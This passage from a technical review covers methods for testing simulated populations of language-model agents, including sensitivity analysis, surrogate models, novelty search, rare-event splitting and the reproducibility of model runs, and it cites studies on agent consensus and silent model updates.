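Two of their choices may not suit language-model agents. They ran no replicates for the Sobol analysis, which was reasonable because chance accounted for only 0.88% of the variance in their model. A tester should check this share before skipping replicates. They also narrowed the range for the initial number of agents because the population died out in almost 90% of runs with the wider range. This gave them more surviving populations to analyse, but the Sobol indices describe only the narrower range.

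### A protocol for rules as well as numbers

Many important choices in an agent population are not numbers, such as whether agents act in turn or all at once. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, propose a protocol that can include such choices. Prompt wordings and models could enter in the same way. The protocol covers four goals:

1. Check whether a result is robust.
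2. Find which elements affect it most.
3. Find how they interact.
4. Find the direction in which each one moves the outcome.

For the first three, Borgonovo and colleagues use a factorial design (a grid of combinations) to calculate *finite change indices*. These divide the difference between two configurations into the effect of each change alone and the effects of their interactions. In the two-input lake, going from the best configuration to the worst lowers the final stock by 844 units. Slower regrowth alone accounts for 145 of these, the smaller starting stock alone for none, and the interaction for 699. Unlike Sobol indices, finite change indices measure effects between two particular configurations, in the units of the outcome.

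*Individual conditional expectation plots*, adapted to outcomes that vary by chance, can show the direction of an input's effect. Each line shows how the outcome for one configuration changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. If some lines rise and others fall, the input raises the outcome in some configurations and lowers it in others, which an average line would hide.

They apply the protocol to the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of how organisations make decisions, and report insights that varying one input at a time would have missed. The main weakness of a grid is that it includes only a few values of each input. If the lake survives when agents remember one round or twenty but collapses when they remember five, a grid that tests only one and twenty will miss the collapse. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional two-valued input.

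### Sweeping the number of agents

Population size is an especially important input because testers often try a small population before someone deploys a large one. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported that some models could reach consensus in groups of 1,000. The research behind the article began with *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

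Each agent in their simulations holds one of two opinions with meaningless names, and the group starts evenly split. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the other agents' opinions and picks an opinion for itself. It has no memory and gets no reward for agreeing. If *m* is the average opinion, from −1 to 1, the probability that an agent picks the first option is approximately

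*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

De Marzo and colleagues use a number *β*, the *majority force*, to measure how strongly agents follow the majority. If *β* is zero, agents choose at random. The same formula describes atoms in a magnet that tend to align with one another. The researchers use this analogy to derive that a group of *N* agents will agree quickly only if *β* is larger than about ½ ln *N*. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

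For most models, the majority force *β* fell as groups grew. The largest group that can readily agree is the one where the falling *β* meets the rising threshold. The estimates for this size are about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. All ten models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these limits may not apply to current ones.

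The number of runs behind these results varies greatly with group size. For groups of 50, the paper used 20 runs per model. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku reached it in none. To measure how long agreement takes, the April 2025 version of the paper used five runs for most group sizes, but only three for GPT-4 Turbo groups of 500 and one for a GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is above 86% after 20 successes in 20 runs, but only above 5% after one success in one run. Repeating runs with large groups takes more computation because both the number of calls and the length of each prompt grow with the number of agents. Giving each agent ten turns takes about 400 times as much prompt text for 1,000 agents as for 50.

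The claim about 1,000 agents is more credible than if it rested on a single run alone, because it is also based on the measured majority force and a formula that fits nine of the ten models well. This evidence is indirect, since for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that version of the paper gives an estimate based on the majority force but no measured times to agreement.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) made a much denser sweep. They used a two-word naming game in which agents remember five encounters. An agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so they recorded the model's word probabilities for each one in advance. The simulated agents then drew words from this table instead of calling the model, which made it possible to simulate 100,000 populations of a given size. The results closely matched those from agents that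 did call the model.

For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose steeply with size.

| Agents | Share settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

A few chance early meetings can decide the outcome in a small population, but their effect averages out in a large one, where the word that the agents' responses favour wins. Population size therefore changes both the average outcome and how much it depends on chance. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With Llama 3.1 and the words "straight" and "gay", single agents preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

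The two sweeps seem to conflict, since larger groups found it harder to agree in one and became more predictable in the other. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents can see. De Marzo's agents see the whole group, while agents in the naming game see only their own recent partners. The effect of group size on agreement in one population may therefore not hold in another with a different pattern of contact.

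Changing the number of agents often changes something else. Raising the number of agents fishing a lake from 50 to 500 cuts each agent's share of the regrowth by 90%, so a collapse might have nothing to do with how larger groups behave. The tester could keep the share constant by making the lake ten times as large. Each agent also sees ten others, which is a fifth of a population of 50 but only a fiftieth of a population of 500, so the tester should run the larger population with both 10 and 100 visible agents. In De Marzo and colleagues' study, larger groups meant longer prompts. They tested whether the models got worse at counting items in longer lists and found no major difference, which makes it less likely that prompt length alone weakened the majority force.

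### How far language-model studies have gone

Full global sensitivity analysis seems to be missing from published work on populations of language-model agents. Ye and colleagues varied three numerical inputs to their simulated social network separately: how often agents are active, how much they remember and how many posts they see. Changing the memory length significantly altered assortativity in three of four models, by 0.063 to 0.092. Changing the number of visible posts altered it by at most 0.015. Because they changed one input at a time, we can't tell from their results whether memory matters more when agents are more active. They write that systematic analysis across such choices remains less developed than individual checks.

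The number of calls, 256 million for the lake, is the obvious obstacle. Screening reduces it but may not reduce it enough. If Morris screening left three important inputs, a Saltelli design with *N* = 512 and ten replicates would still take 25,600 runs, or 128 million calls.

A table of stored responses, like that of Flint and colleagues, could remove the need for most of these model calls when the agents are very simple. A tester can then vary the number of agents or the pattern of meetings without calling the model again, and can recalculate the probabilities for other temperatures from the model's original scores. The fishing agents have far too many possible histories for such a table, since each prompt can contain several rounds of catches and free-form messages. For populations like theirs, a tester can screen the inputs with a few thousand runs and then estimate the Sobol indices with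 a surrogate model, a fast statistical model fitted to completed runs.

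## Choosing the next runs with surrogate models and directed search

The designs in the previous section fix every configuration before the first run. A tester can instead use the completed runs to decide what to run next. A surrogate model can map the typical outcome over the whole range of inputs with fewer runs, and a search algorithm can find outcomes that nobody thought to test for. But runs chosen this way are no longer a fair sample. If the lake collapses in half of a search's runs, the tester learns that collapse is possible and how to cause it, but the 50% rate depends on which configurations the search tried.

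### Predicting runs that nobody has made

The most common surrogate for simulations is a *Gaussian process*. It assumes that similar configurations have similar averages, so every completed run is also evidence about its neighbours. Baker and colleagues give a standard formula for the correlation between the averages of two configurations *x* and *w*:

*c* = exp[−Σ (*x*_j − *w*_j)²/*θ*_j].

The sum covers all the inputs. A large *θ*_j means that input *j* can change a lot without changing the outcome much. Software estimates each *θ*_j from the completed runs, along with the overall average *μ*, the standard deviation σ_Z of the configurations' true averages, and the standard deviation σ between runs of the same configuration.

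Suppose the tester has made *r* runs of one configuration, A, with an average outcome of *ȳ*. The predicted average for another configuration is

*μ* + *c* × *g* × (*ȳ* − *μ*), with *g* = σ_Z²/(σ_Z² + σ²/*r*),

and the variance of this prediction is σ_Z² × (1 − *c*²*g*). The factor *g* measures how far to trust the runs of A, and approaches one as *r* grows. For the lake, let *μ* be 500 units, σ_Z 300 and σ 250, and let the runs of A average 700 units.

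| Configuration | Correlation with A | Prediction after one run of A | Prediction after ten runs of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 618 ± 192 | 687 ± 76 |
| B, close to A | 0.95 | 612 ± 205 | 678 ± 119 |
| C, far from A | 0.1 | 512 ± 299 | 519 ± 299 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. For C, the prediction stays close to the overall average and the uncertainty close to its maximum, so the tester can see that the runs of A provide almost no information about C. These uncertainties are for a configuration's average. A single new run also varies by chance, so its variance is larger by σ².

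With many completed configurations, the formulas use matrices. Let *Y* be the vector of observed averages, *k* the covariances between the new configuration and each completed one, and *K* the covariances among the completed ones, with σ²/*r* added along the diagonal. The prediction is *μ* + *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹(*Y* − *μ*), with variance σ_Z² − *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*k*. The inverse of *K* prevents two nearly identical configurations from counting as two pieces of evidence.

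Using the same σ for every configuration is often wrong, because lakes near the threshold of collapse vary much more than others. *Stochastic kriging* therefore estimates the variance from the replicates of each configuration and fits a second Gaussian process to the logarithms of these variances. Every configuration needs enough replicates to estimate its variance. A later method, hetGP, fits the average and the variance together and doesn't require a minimum number of replicates per configuration.

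The spread of results across repeated runs is still harder to predict than their average. Baker and colleagues simulated catching and marking 100 fish in a lake, later catching 100 again, and counting the marked fish in the second catch. They ran the simulation 20 times for each of 20 population sizes. A surrogate with constant noise and one with varying noise both predicted the average well, except near 800 fish, where runs varied most. The varying-noise surrogate described the spread better but didn't fully reproduce it.

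Both surrogates also assume that the results of repeated runs of one configuration follow a bell curve. Baker and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, as in a simulated Ebola epidemic where identical inputs led to two separate groups of case counts. If a lake either survives or collapses, a classifier that predicts the probability of collapse makes more sense. Because prompts and models have no numerical scale, the simplest way to include them is to fit a separate surrogate for each.

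### Repeating a configuration or trying a new one

Suppose the tester has made one run of A and can make only one more, either a second run of A or a first run of B. The table shows the typical error in the two predicted averages after each choice, using the numbers from the example above. The rows differ only in how much runs of B vary.

| Standard deviation between runs of B | Typical error after repeating A | Typical error after trying B |
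|---|---|---|
| 250 units | 163 | 159 |
| 500 units | 163 | 185 |

Trying B is slightly better if B is no noisier than A. If B is twice as noisy, repeating A is better, even for predicting B.

*Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) derives the general condition for when to repeat a tested configuration. Repeating is the best next step if the noise at every untested configuration exceeds a bound that depends on where the completed runs lie. The best step here is the one that gives the lowest prediction variance, averaged over the whole range of inputs. The algorithm can also look several runs ahead, because a new configuration tried now can be repeated later.

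In a test with one input and 500 runs, one of the two most accurate versions used 60 distinct configurations and repeated some about thirty times. In a simulated epidemic, the strategies predicted the average about equally well, but those that repeated configurations more often gave better predictions of the average and spread together. Most of the runs went to the noisy region where an outbreak either dies out quickly or infects much of the population. Repeats also reduce computing time, because the surrogate can use one average per configuration. With 2,000 runs of 200 configurations, the main calculation is about 1,000 times smaller.

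Baker and colleagues compared a fixed design with this method on a simulation of oxygen in the South Atlantic, using 1,000 runs for each. The fixed design made 20 runs at each of 50 locations, and its typical error was 2.06 with a constant-noise surrogate and 1.99 with a varying-noise one. This method made five runs at each location and then chose the other 750 one by one, which reduced the error to 1.57. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the runs well, and the advantage held across a hundred repetitions of the experiment.

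### A classifier for foxes and bandicoots

*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate model to predict how runs of a simulation will end. In the simulation, foxes eat bandicoots (small marsupials), bandicoots eat grass, and people hunt both animals in certain zones. Thirteen numerical inputs vary from run to run, and a run can end with both species alive, only the bandicoots alive, or neither alive.

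They began with 650 configurations from a Latin hypercube and made five runs of each. Both species died out in 60% of these 3,250 runs. They then narrowed three of the input ranges to exclude regions where extinction was nearly certain, drew 650 new configurations, and made 20 runs of each. They used the resulting 13,000 runs to train a small neural network to predict how a run would end from its inputs.

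The network predicted 80.1% of endings correctly, compared with 58% for always guessing that both species survive. Runs of the same configuration can end differently, so perfect accuracy was impossible. The team estimated the maximum at 89.6%, the share of runs that matched the median ending of their configuration. The network therefore achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over the simple guess. Its errors were mainly near the boundary between both species surviving and the foxes dying out.

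The true ceiling is probably somewhat lower, because each median comes from the same runs it is compared with. If two endings were equally likely, nobody could predict more than 50% of runs, but with 20 replicates this method would give an average ceiling of 59%.

The team also used the network to calculate Sobol indices and compared them with a linear analysis of the same runs. The energy that bandicoots gain from eating explained 0.09% of the variance in the linear analysis, but its total Sobol index was 45.9%, the highest of any input. Alone, it accounted for 7.6% of the variance, so most of its influence came through interactions with other inputs. For example, more hunting zones helped both species survive if bandicoots gained a lot of energy from eating, but hastened collapse if they gained little.

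The contrast is real, but the two analyses did not measure quite the same thing. The linear analysis used the outcomes of single runs, coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, while the Sobol indices describe the network's predicted probability that both species survive. That probability contains no chance variation between runs. Errors in the network's predictions also affect the indices.

### Grouping runs by their output

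A classifier needs a list of endings. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models stratifies in-silico tumor spheroid simulations*, start without one. Their method, SSRCA, has five steps:

1. Simulate many configurations, with several runs of each.
2. Summarise each run as a list of numbers of fixed length. For the lake, this could be the stock after every round.
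3. Reduce the list to a few numbers by combining measurements that vary together.
4. Cluster the runs into groups with similar numbers.
5. Analyse which input values are typical of each group.

They applied this to simulated tumours whose cells move, divide and die depending on the nutrients around them. They varied ten inputs, two at a time, in 54,450 runs. The method found four typical patterns of growth and four influential inputs, broadly in line with a Sobol analysis. Unlike Sobol indices, the groups show which input values lead to which pattern. But varying only two inputs at a time can't reveal interactions among three or more. Such interactions accounted for 17% of the variance in the simulation with foxes and bandicoots.

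To check the groups, Rohr and Nardini split the ten runs of each configuration into two halves. They formed the groups from one half and labeled each configuration with its most common group. They then counted how many runs in the other half fell into that group. For the lake, a low score could mean that the groups are arbitrary or that one configuration leads to several endings. Plotting the runs of a few low-scoring configurations would help distinguish the two.

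### Thresholds and held-out runs

Many statistical surrogates assume smooth behaviour. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (Norton, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) warns that this assumption may not hold at tipping points. Suppose lakes end with 800 units if the catch limit is below 3.5 and with nothing if it is above. A surrogate fitted to runs with limits of 3 and 4 will predict about 400 units halfway between them, although no lake ends with that amount.

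The tester can discover this by making runs that the surrogate has never seen. These should be whole configurations. If some replicates of a configuration are in the fitting data and others in the test data, the surrogate can do well by remembering the configuration. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, recommend checking the stated uncertainty as well as the size of the errors. For each held-out result *y*, with prediction *ŷ* and predicted standard deviation *s*, the tester calculates

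*Q* = average of [(*y* − *ŷ*)/*s*]².

*Q* should be close to one. A much larger value means that the surrogate is overconfident.

Suppose the tester holds out 50 configurations and runs each enough times to know its average well. The surrogate's predictions are off by 20 units for 45 of them and by 400 for the five nearest the threshold. The typical error, the square root of the average squared error, is 128 units. If the surrogate gave a standard deviation of 50 everywhere, *Q* is 6.5. The tester can't tell from either number where the large errors are, so they should also plot the errors against each input. More runs near the threshold would then help, as would using a classifier to predict whether the lake collapses and a Gaussian process to predict the stock in lakes that survive.

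Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a classifier. If 5% of lakes collapse, a surrogate that never predicts collapse is right 95% of the time. Saves, Palar and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives and scores such a surrogate at zero. They also point out that equally accurate surrogates can rely on different inputs. If two surrogates attribute collapse to different inputs, the tester should vary those inputs in new runs of the simulation itself.

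### Searching for trouble

Surrogates can also guide a search for the best or worst outcome, a method called Bayesian optimisation. *MALBO* (2025) uses it with Gaussian processes to choose teams of language-model agents. An AI agent can also choose the next runs. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), an agent searching unknown functions did substantially better with a surrogate than with only a command line. Without the surrogate, it usually started with the corners and centre of the range. Its strategies included adjusting one input at a time, and it sometimes built its own Gaussian process.

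In an earlier paper, *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1996) used a search algorithm to try to "break" a model's conclusions. In the lake example, a tester could start with random configurations close to the standard one, keep those with the lowest final stock, combine and slightly alter their input values, and repeat. Miller applied this method to World3, a well-known simulation of global development, and found small changes that had powerful effects when combined.

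A search like this will pick out configurations that scored badly by chance along with those that are actually bad. Suppose 200 configurations all have a true average of 500 units, and the tester runs each one ten times. The lowest of the 200 observed averages will typically be about 280, even though that configuration is no worse than the others. The tester should rerun whatever the search finds with new random seeds and report only the new results.

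Miller's method also requires researchers to specify what to look for. *Novelty search* instead rewards any configuration whose behaviour differs from those already found. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the usual measure of novelty, a behaviour's average distance from the most similar earlier behaviours. It also notes that the search can wander unproductively when the range of possible behaviours is unrestricted.

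Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, adapted novelty search to agent-based models and replaced the distances with a grid. For the lake, one axis of the grid could be the final stock and the other the inequality between the agents' catches. Their method, pattern space exploration, works like this:

1. Run some random configurations and count how many results land in each cell of the grid.
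2. Draw two configurations at random and keep the one whose cell has the lower count. Do this again to get a second parent.
3. Mix the parents' input values, alter them slightly and run the new configuration.
4. Update the counts, keep one configuration per occupied cell, and return to step 2.

The search generates more new configurations from those in rarely visited cells, so it keeps moving towards unusual results. Chérel and colleagues tested it on a simulation of collective motion with several known patterns. The search found all of them and performed much better than a regular grid of inputs, a Latin hypercube or a Sobol sequence, another way of spreading configurations evenly. In a simulation of cities in Russia and the former Soviet Union, it also found highly unrealistic histories, which count as evidence against the model. In a population of AI agents, such a result might point to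 a fault in the simulated environment.

If runs vary by chance, the search places each configuration on the grid by the median of its replicates. A configuration in which the lake collapses in 35% of runs therefore counts as one in which it survives, and the search may never record the collapse. Making the share of collapsed runs an axis of the grid would fix this. The search can also miss behavior that the axes don't measure. For example, if agents use their messages to shut a few others out of the fishing, the final stock may still look ordinary.

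### Finding where failures cluster

A list of failures is more useful if the tester knows what they have in common. *Scenario discovery* looks for a simple region of the inputs that contains most of the failures. It is part of exploratory modelling, which *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models* describes as running a large ensemble of what-if scenarios and searching it for those that matter most, rather than trying to predict the most likely future.

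Suppose a tester samples 2,000 lake runs with a Latin hypercube, and 300 of them collapse. The region with a regrowth rate below 0.2 and a catch limit above 4 contains 250 of the runs, and 210 of those collapse. The region's *coverage*, its share of all the collapses, is 210/300, or 70%. Its *density*, the share of its runs that collapse, is 210/250, or 84%. A larger region usually has higher coverage and lower density, so the tester has to balance the two. Because the algorithm picks the boundaries to fit the observed failures, the tester should check both numbers on new runs.

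Saves, Mastio and colleagues found such a region with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the runs at the input value that best separates their outcomes. Both species usually died out if hunting zones covered more than 31% of the grassland and the hunting quota for bandicoots exceeded 18%. The average outcome in this region was 0.08, where 0 means neither species survived and 1 means both did. This implies that 84% to 92% of the region's runs ended in extinction (its density), depending on whether one or both species survived in the other runs. Since the region makes up about 57% of the input range and 60% of all runs ended in extinction, it contained roughly 79% to 87% of all extinctions (its coverage). The remaining extinctions had other causes, such as bandicoots gaining too little energy from food.

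### Splitting a rare event into stages

Some failures are too rare for any of these methods to measure. *Importance splitting* divides the path to a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose a well-managed lake collapses in one run out of 1,000. For that to happen, its stock must fall below 600 units, then 300, then 50.

1. Make 100 runs from the start. In ten of them, the stock falls below 600. Save the complete state at that moment.
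2. Restart each of these ten states ten times with new random draws. In ten of the 100 restarts, the stock falls below 300. Save these states.
3. Restart each of the new states ten times. Ten of these 100 restarts end in collapse.

The estimated probability of collapse is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. Estimating it takes at most 1.5 million model calls, and fewer in practice because the restarts skip the early rounds.

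If the restarts were independent, each stage would have a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(100 × 0.1), or 0.09, and the product would have a relative variance of 1.09³ − 1, or about 0.30. The standard error would therefore be about 54% of the estimate. Ordinary runs would need about 3,400 repetitions, or 17 million calls, to be as precise. The real advantage is smaller because restarts from the same state share a history, and all ten collapses could descend from one original run. The safest way to estimate the error is to repeat the whole procedure several times from the start and treat each repetition as one observation.

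*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses an adaptive version that chooses the levels as it goes. At each stage, it discards the cases furthest from the event, copies the rest and makes the copies diverge. Parulekar and Liu used it to estimate how often small language models would rank a particular word first, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Estimators of such rare events can return exactly zero when they find no cases. For the lake, a zero would mean only that no restart got through the last stage.

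They also show that the best estimator depends on how much overestimates and underestimates each matter. Their estimator often did best when the two counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized heavily, as may well be the case in a safety test.

Splitting works well only if the levels reflect real progress towards the event. The ideal measure would be the probability that the current run will eventually fail, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that calculating it includes solving the original problem. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten word fragments. The lake's stock is a reasonable substitute, but it misses some dangers. For example, a lake with 700 units whose agents have just started retaliating may be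 closer to collapse than a calm one with 550.

### What a restart needs

Restarting a language model is simple in principle, because the probability of each new word fragment depends only on the text before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). The model can therefore continue from that text alone, as long as the model and its sampling settings stay the same.

A population has more state to save. For the lake, the saved state must include the stock, the round, the order of turns, the network, every agent's memory and any unread messages. If a provider stores part of an agent's history on its own servers, the tester needs a copy of that too. At temperature zero, the model may add almost no variation between restarts, so only the environment would make them differ.

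Actions outside the simulation are harder to undo, because restoring an agent's memory does not unsend an email or reverse a change to a shared file. The tester has to replace email, file storage and similar services with simulated ones whose state can also be saved. Alisch and colleagues copied and restarted a whole population of 50 agents, but they did so to study memory and personality. Splitting itself seems untried on populations of language-model agents.

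### From possible to probable

Yang and colleagues make the same distinction for tests of single models. Finding a prompt that makes a model fail does not establish how often it fails. A tester who has oversampled dangerous configurations can still estimate the overall failure rate, but only by reweighting the results.

Suppose 5% of the lakes that matter in practice have very slow regrowth. To learn more about them, the tester spends half of 200 runs there. Forty of these 100 runs collapse, along with one of the 100 runs of other lakes. The raw collapse rate is 41/200, or 20.5%. The reweighted rate is

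0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%.

*Importance sampling* weights each run *y* by *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability of that run under the conditions of interest and *q*(*y*) is its probability under the tester's own sampling. Splitting doesn't need these weights, because the agents and rules never change and multiplying the stage probabilities already accounts for the restarts.

Yang and colleagues apply importance sampling to the language model itself. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, sample from the copy and reweight the samples. In their most verifiable tests, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million, even counting the training. The two models they used are small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

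The weak point of altering the model is the weights. Each text's weight is the product of the ratios for all its word fragments, so small differences compound over a long text. If the altered copy also misses one of the ways the event can happen, a few texts with huge weights can dominate the estimate, or the estimate can come out far too low. In a lake run with 5,000 model calls, suppose each choice is about 10% more or less likely under the altered model than the original, in random directions. The logarithm of the weight would then have a standard deviation of about 6.7, so a run one standard deviation above the median would count about 800 times as much as the median run. For whole populations, splitting therefore looks more promising than altering the agents.

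Results from novelty search and genetic algorithms usually can't be reweighted, because nobody knows how likely the search was to reach each configuration. If such a search finds a collapse, the tester should run that configuration again several times, independently, to estimate how often it collapses. The overall risk also depends on how often that configuration occurs in practice, which the tester can't learn by searching a simulation.

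## Making the runs repeatable and affordable

A fixed seed alone does not make hundreds or thousands of runs repeatable, because the tester usually relies on shared servers and on a model that its provider may change before the runs are finished. But most questions about a population only require the statistics to be repeatable, which is easier to achieve. The cost depends mainly on the number of model calls. The lake example needs 9 million calls for Morris screening and 256 million for the Saltelli design.

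### Why the same seed can give different text

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or word fragment) and so should always give the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies when asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

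The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests in batches and splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so other people's requests can change the rounding in the tester's own. The effect on the probabilities is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is ranked first. At higher temperatures, a seed can fix the random draw, but the same draw may select a different token because the probabilities have shifted. In ordinary language-model inference, the same batch gives exactly the same result every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the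 common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

The number and type of graphics chips also affect whether a run can be reproduced exactly, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Variation between runs is worse for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

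A population makes many calls, and a rerun can diverge from the original at any of them. If rounding changed the action in only one call out of 1,000, a rerun of the lake's 5,000 calls would have less than a 1% chance of matching the original throughout.

### What batch-invariant inference fixes and costs

*Batch-invariant* inference splits every sum the same way, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds instead of 26.

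The serving program vLLM now offers batch invariance as a setting, though it is still in beta. Its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, includes an example with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.7, so testers can get repeatable replies while still sampling at random.

The slowdown can be much greater with large models. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that batch-invariant inference reduced tokens per second by up to 74%. In one test with Qwen3-235B, 300 requests took about 124 seconds instead of 37. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs repeatable output can slow a batch by 56%, because every request in the batch then has to use the slower calculations.

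CoRun avoids most of these slower calculations. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the replies in batches padded to a constant size. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant inference. Padding wastes computing power when few requests are active, so the method suits an ensemble with enough simultaneous runs to keep the server busy.

Neither method guarantees the same output on different hardware or software versions. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) describes a language-model simulation that repeated exactly on a fixed local set-up but still showed numerical differences between computer architectures.

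When a run can't be repeated exactly, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends measuring how much replays differ when nothing is changed, and reporting only effects at least that large. In an ensemble, the spread between replicates already includes this noise.

### Which tasks need an exact copy

An exact copy of a run adds no new observation, so a tester needs new runs from the same distribution to estimate how often the lake collapses. Rounding noise does no harm if it is independent between runs and the configuration stays the same. Alisch and colleagues did not fix the model's sampling seeds in their ten social worlds.

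| Task | What has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Estimate a collapse rate or compare two configurations | The distribution of outcomes |
| Check another team's result | The distribution of outcomes, with the same model version |
| Pair runs by seed | The random draws, and the model's reply to an identical prompt |
| Find a software fault in one run | The recorded events of that run |
| Branch from a saved state | The state, followed by new random draws |

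To find a software fault, the tester can replay a run exactly even if the model is unpredictable, by recording its replies and feeding them back in. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for this:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
2. The software around the model always responds to the same input in the same way.
3. The log contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
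4. Before reusing a recorded reply, the software checks that the request matches the one in the log.

Without the check in step 4, a run could reuse an old reply for a prompt that has since changed, and the error would be easy to miss. This could happen, for example, if a correction to the code changed an agent's prompt in round 40.

A replay from the log shows how the recorded run unfolded, but not what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. To find that out, the tester has to switch to the live model at the point of the change and run several branches from there. Rerunning an agent with a saved tool response also tests something different from rerunning it with a live tool whose data have changed, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out.

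When a tester calls the model again during a replay, the agent may choose a different action, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends reporting how often it chooses the same one.

### Models that change under one name

Rounding noise tends to average out over many runs, but the effect of a model change doesn't. Suppose a tester runs the lake with one catch limit in May and another in June, and the provider updates the model in between. The difference in outcomes then combines the effects of the catch limit and the update, and more runs in June can't separate them.

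General model names are the least safe for repeatable runs because the version behind them can change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten releases in 19 months. All nine providers they examined also offered versioned names, but only two publicly listed which version each general name currently pointed to.

Even a dated model version may not behave the same way over time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 to make investment decisions about start-ups in September 2025 and again a year later, using identical prompts. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect was about four fifths as large the second time, and the pattern of biases differed significantly. The cause could be a change in the provider's infrastructure, filters or default settings.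 However, the software did not store the model name that the server returned in 2025, so the evidence that both runs used the same version is incomplete.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger change with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. A measure of an evaluating model's influence on agents' preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but a fault in the test software could also produce the zeros.

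Changes to a model are easy to miss when its name stays the same. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of such a model's bias halved while another did not change, so checking only the stable component of this Claude model would not have detected the difference.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months to see how often the models changed (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). They sent the single letter "x", requested one token, and compared the probabilities that the server reported for the most likely tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, and none in the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. The average rate was 0.86 changes per hosted model per year. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be about a 3% chance that one would interrupt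 an ensemble run over two weeks, and a 58% chance for an ensemble run over a year.

This test uses very few tokens, but it needs probabilities, which only some providers report. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the replies. Both tests can detect changes too small to affect a population. A tester can check for more relevant changes by repeating a standard set of lake runs at the start, middle and end of the ensemble.

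The simplest way to protect a comparison from model updates is to randomize the order of runs across all configurations, so that an update doesn't fall between one configuration and the next. If the model does change, the tester can compare configurations separately before and after the change. The software should also store the model name that the server returns, because a provider can redirect requests to another model. From 8 October 2026, for example, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

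Running a model with public weights on one's own servers gives the most control. Alisch and colleagues did this because they needed the same model for all ten worlds. Before the first run, they recorded digital fingerprints of the weights and the serving software so they could verify that neither had changed. Renting the same model from several hosts is riskier. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that stability differed substantially between hosts.

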